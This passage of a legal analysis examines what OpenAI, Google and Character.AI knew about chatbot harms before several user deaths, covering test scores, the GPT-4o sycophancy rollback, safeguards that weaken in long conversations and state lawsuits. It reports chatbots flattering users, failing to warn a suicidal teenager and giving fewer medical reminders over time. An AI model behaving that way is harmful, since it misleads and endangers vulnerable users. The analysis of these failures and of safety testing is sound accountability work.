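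The preparedness team tests for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Several more weeks of that work might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would respond to a lonely teenager. The complaint's quote from Jan Leike has a similar weakness. He resigned days after the launch and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he led research on controlling much more powerful future systems. A jury could learn something about OpenAI's priorities from his criticism, but little about what the company knew of suicidal users.

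OpenAI's later test results are better evidence. In August 2025 it published a report on GPT-5 that also included scores for GPT-4o. Edelson PC infers from the report that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which the model scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI used conversations with several turns, the score fell to 73.5%.

This comparison suggests the earlier test missed a serious weakness. The two tests used different prompts, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI also published the lower score almost four months after Adam's death. To prove that OpenAI knew of the weakness in time to help him, the family needs to find an earlier test or a warning that testing single questions was not enough. If there was neither, the family can still argue that a careful company would have tested long conversations,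 because people use the product that way.

### The sycophancy rollback and long conversations

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 provides clearer evidence of a warning. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that, before the launch, some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The company released the update because formal tests looked good and users who tried it liked it. OpenAI said this had been the wrong call and admitted that the tests it used to approve releases had not included a specific one for sycophancy.

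The families can use this account to show that human testers noticed a problem and the company gave more weight to its measurements. OpenAI can point out that the testers' concerns were vague and that it began withdrawing the update within days, which is hard to reconcile with conscious disregard.

Edelson PC's complaint in Adam's case quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was explaining an update it released about two weeks after Adam died, so the statement can't establish what the company knew about the version he used. It is much more relevant to Allan Brooks, who began his long conversation about pi that May.

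In its August 2025 post, OpenAI introduced its admission about long conversations with the words "We have learned over time". The phrase implies that OpenAI knew of the problem before publishing the post, and discovery could show how much earlier. If engineers had described the problem in a report from early 2025, Adam's family would have evidence that OpenAI knew its protection weakened in the kind of long conversations he had with ChatGPT.

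OpenAI says it is working to fix the problem. Edelson PC also calls the explanation a distraction, because it thinks the main cause was the rule change and because ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even at the start of a conversation. The lawyers can argue both points, but OpenAI will ask which failure led to his death.

Scott Winters's complaint describes a similar decline. In October 2024 ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh. His lawyers say ChatGPT gave fewer of these reminders as his conversations with it grew longer. He had the embolism in July 2025, six weeks before OpenAI's post, so his lawyers also need to show that the company knew earlier.

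### OpenAI's estimates of users in danger

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Based on the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, though some may be in both groups.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and difficult to measure, and that its estimates could change. It also said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians, and that a new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm. OpenAI can use the improvement to show that it took the problem seriously, though families can also argue from it that GPT-4o could have been safer.

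The estimates show how many people in danger were using ChatGPT, but not how many it harmed. Altman had earlier said that about 1,500 people a week may have talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died, but this is weaker evidence. He started from an estimate of suicides worldwide and assumed that about a tenth of the people who died had used ChatGPT, so a jury should not treat the result as a count from OpenAI's records.

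The law also limits how a jury can use the larger figures. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that jurors may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, though they may consider the risk to others when deciding how bad its conduct was. A lawyer could therefore tell jurors that OpenAI knew a million people were at risk, but could not ask them to punish the company for harm to each of those people.

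The dates of OpenAI's publications matter because each family has to show what the company knew before the family's loss. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that some early testers of GPT-4o had used language suggesting an emotional bond with it. In March 2025, it published the trial with the MIT Media Lab that linked heavy use to loneliness and dependence.

| OpenAI publication | Kind of knowledge | Cases in which the harm came later |
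|---|---|---|
| August 2024: early testers bonding with GPT-4o | General risk | *Raine*, *Winters*, *Shamblin*, *Lyons*, *Habib* |
| March 2025: heavy users lonelier and more dependent | General risk | *Raine*, *Winters*, *Shamblin*, *Lyons*, *Habib* |
| May 2025: no release test for sycophancy | A missing safeguard | *Winters*, *Shamblin*, *Lyons*, *Habib* |
| August 2025: safeguards weaken in long chats | A failing safeguard | *Habib* |
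| October 2025: estimates of users in crisis | General risk | *Habib* |

*Habib* has the strongest public record of what the company knew, because Mathias died after all of these publications. But OpenAI had changed its models by then, so his family needs to prove that the newer models still had the same weaknesses.

### Early warnings at Google and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on a chatbot called LaMDA at Google before founding Character.AI. Megan Garcia's lawyers alleged that Google had refused to release the technology because it did not meet the company's safety standards, and that the two men left to release something similar themselves. The lawyers also alleged that Google knew about the danger and still supported Character.AI.

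Some of the warnings were public. The two founders co-wrote a 2022 paper on LaMDA warning that people might attribute a personality to such a system and that someone might use it to deceive or manipulate them. A year earlier, Google researchers including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had helped write a paper warning that people tend to see meaning and intention in fluent text even when there is none.

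These papers are good evidence that the founders and Google knew about a general risk, but they don't show that anyone foresaw a character encouraging a child's suicide or knew that Sewell Setzer was in danger. Shazeer has said that large companies see "too much brand risk" in launching anything fun. Garcia's side could present that as impatience with safety rules, but "brand risk" can also mean the risk of embarrassment.

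In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Garcia continue with a claim that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, and she found that Garcia had alleged enough, but she did not find that Google knew. Google has said that it and Character.AI are separate companies and that it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

The case settled before a jury could examine this dispute, and no internal documents from the case appear to be public. Lawyers suing over Gemini can't assume that old warnings about LaMDA apply to a later product. A closer source is a 2024 Google DeepMind paper on AI assistants, which warned that users could become emotionally dependent on human-like assistants. But to prove that Google knew Gemini's safeguards were failing, the lawyers will need the company's test results and incident reports.

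### What the state suits add

The states mainly ask whether OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe when the company had reason to know otherwise, so unlike the families, they don't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint contrasts the company's assurances to parents with alleged harm to users, and accuses it of putting growth first "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". Florida can seek civil penalties for willful violations, which include cases where a company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. That standard is easier to meet than the conscious disregard California requires for punitive damages.

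The Florida complaint contains little new information about what the defendants knew. Except for the defendants' public statements, the attorney general pleads everything on information and belief. For Altman's attitude to safety, the complaint relies on a New Yorker article based on interviews with more than 100 people. It also quotes the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which came out in Elon Musk's suit against the company. The quoted entries, about whether to turn OpenAI into a for-profit business, may suggest a motive, but they don't show that anyone knew ChatGPT was harming users.

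In the eight state suits of October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also argue that whistleblowers and other internal critics should have made OpenAI aware of the dangers, and that it kept releasing models without enough testing. They accuse it of breaking a promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. That promise was about controlling future AI, so the alleged breach is better evidence of misleading publicity than of what OpenAI knew about suicidal users.

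The states coordinated their suits, share lawyers and use long identical passages, so their eight complaints don't amount to eight investigations. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

The state suits may prove most useful to families later. Judges in many states will now decide what OpenAI has to produce and what it may keep secret. A family in California could obtain a document that becomes public in Iowa, but would still have to get it admitted as evidence and connect it to the version of ChatGPT that their relative used.

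### How lawyers used internal documents in the social media trials

The chatbot cases lack the internal company evidence that was available in the trial of K.G.M.'s claims against Meta and YouTube. Her lawyers had about three years of discovery in the coordinated California cases before the trial began in January 2026, so they could question executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, about what the companies' own researchers had written.

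One document described Project Myst, a Meta study of teenagers and their parents, which found that parental supervision had little effect on whether teenagers used social media compulsively. This knowledge made it harder for Meta to tell jurors that parents could protect their children with its controls. The jury divided its $6 million award equally between compensation and punitive damages.

The researchers had not studied K.G.M., so her lawyers still had to connect the general findings to her. Families suing OpenAI have the opposite problem, because they have long, detailed records of what happened to one person but almost no documents showing what executives understood. A transcript can make jurors angry at a chatbot, but they are more likely to blame a person if they also see a memo that executives ignored.

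Internal studies can also help prove causation. Lawyers in the federal social media litigation rely on Project Mercury, an experiment in which Meta asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says the method was flawed. OpenAI may have comparable experiments on memory, tone or session length, and a jury would learn much more from them than from a single user's chats.

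Companies also try to withhold such documents by claiming that the documents are confidential communications with lawyers. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that a California federal judge ordered Meta to review again its privilege claims for 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The order did not establish that Meta's claims were wrong, but similar disputes are likely in the chatbot cases, especially over safety reviews that a company's lawyers supervised.

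### Whether these lawsuits discourage safety research

OpenAI did not have to publish its October 2025 estimates. If plaintiffs can use them to prove that it knew people were in danger, another company may decide not to make similar estimates, to avoid creating evidence that a jury could see. It may also avoid testing long conversations or studying whether heavy users become lonelier, for the same reason.

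Some evidence suggests that companies think this way. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. Meta said nobody had deleted any research findings. Even a less drastic response, such as telling staff to discuss safety only by phone, would make problems harder to fix.

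But ignorance protects a company less than this worry suggests. A company can be liable for a danger it never knew about, and avoiding research can lead to punitive damages. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), a woman developed toxic shock syndrome after using the company's tampons. A California appeals court upheld punitive damages, partly because the company had failed to test the tampons adequately despite customer complaints.

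A company that looks for problems and acts on them is in a better legal position than one that does nothing. In 2018 a California appeals court ruled out punitive damages against the utility PG&E over a wildfire that began when a tree touched a power line. Critics said its program for finding dangerous trees was inadequate, but the court saw no evidence of conscious disregard. An AI company could argue that even imperfect research and a partial fix show concern for users.

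The danger of discouraging research is greatest for early and uncertain findings. Suppose a researcher runs a small experiment and finds that a new model might make some users more dependent. The company plans a larger study, but a user dies before the study is finished. If a lawyer can present the first result as proof that the company knew, the next researcher may choose not to record a similar finding. Judges could reduce this risk by making sure jurors hear how uncertain the finding was and what the company did next.

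Lawmakers could also protect some research from discovery. California shields the records of hospital committees that review doctors' mistakes, because doctors may not speak openly if patients can use their comments in court. But the state's courts have refused to create a general privilege for companies that examine their own failures. Such a privilege for AI companies would encourage candor, but it could also keep plaintiffs from obtaining the only report that shows an executive ignored a known danger.

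Companies can't choose to remain ignorant of data the law requires them to collect. Starting in July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots will require operators to report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those figures will be a modest start, since they won't show whether the referrals worked, and a company could raise the numbers by sending more messages that users ignore.
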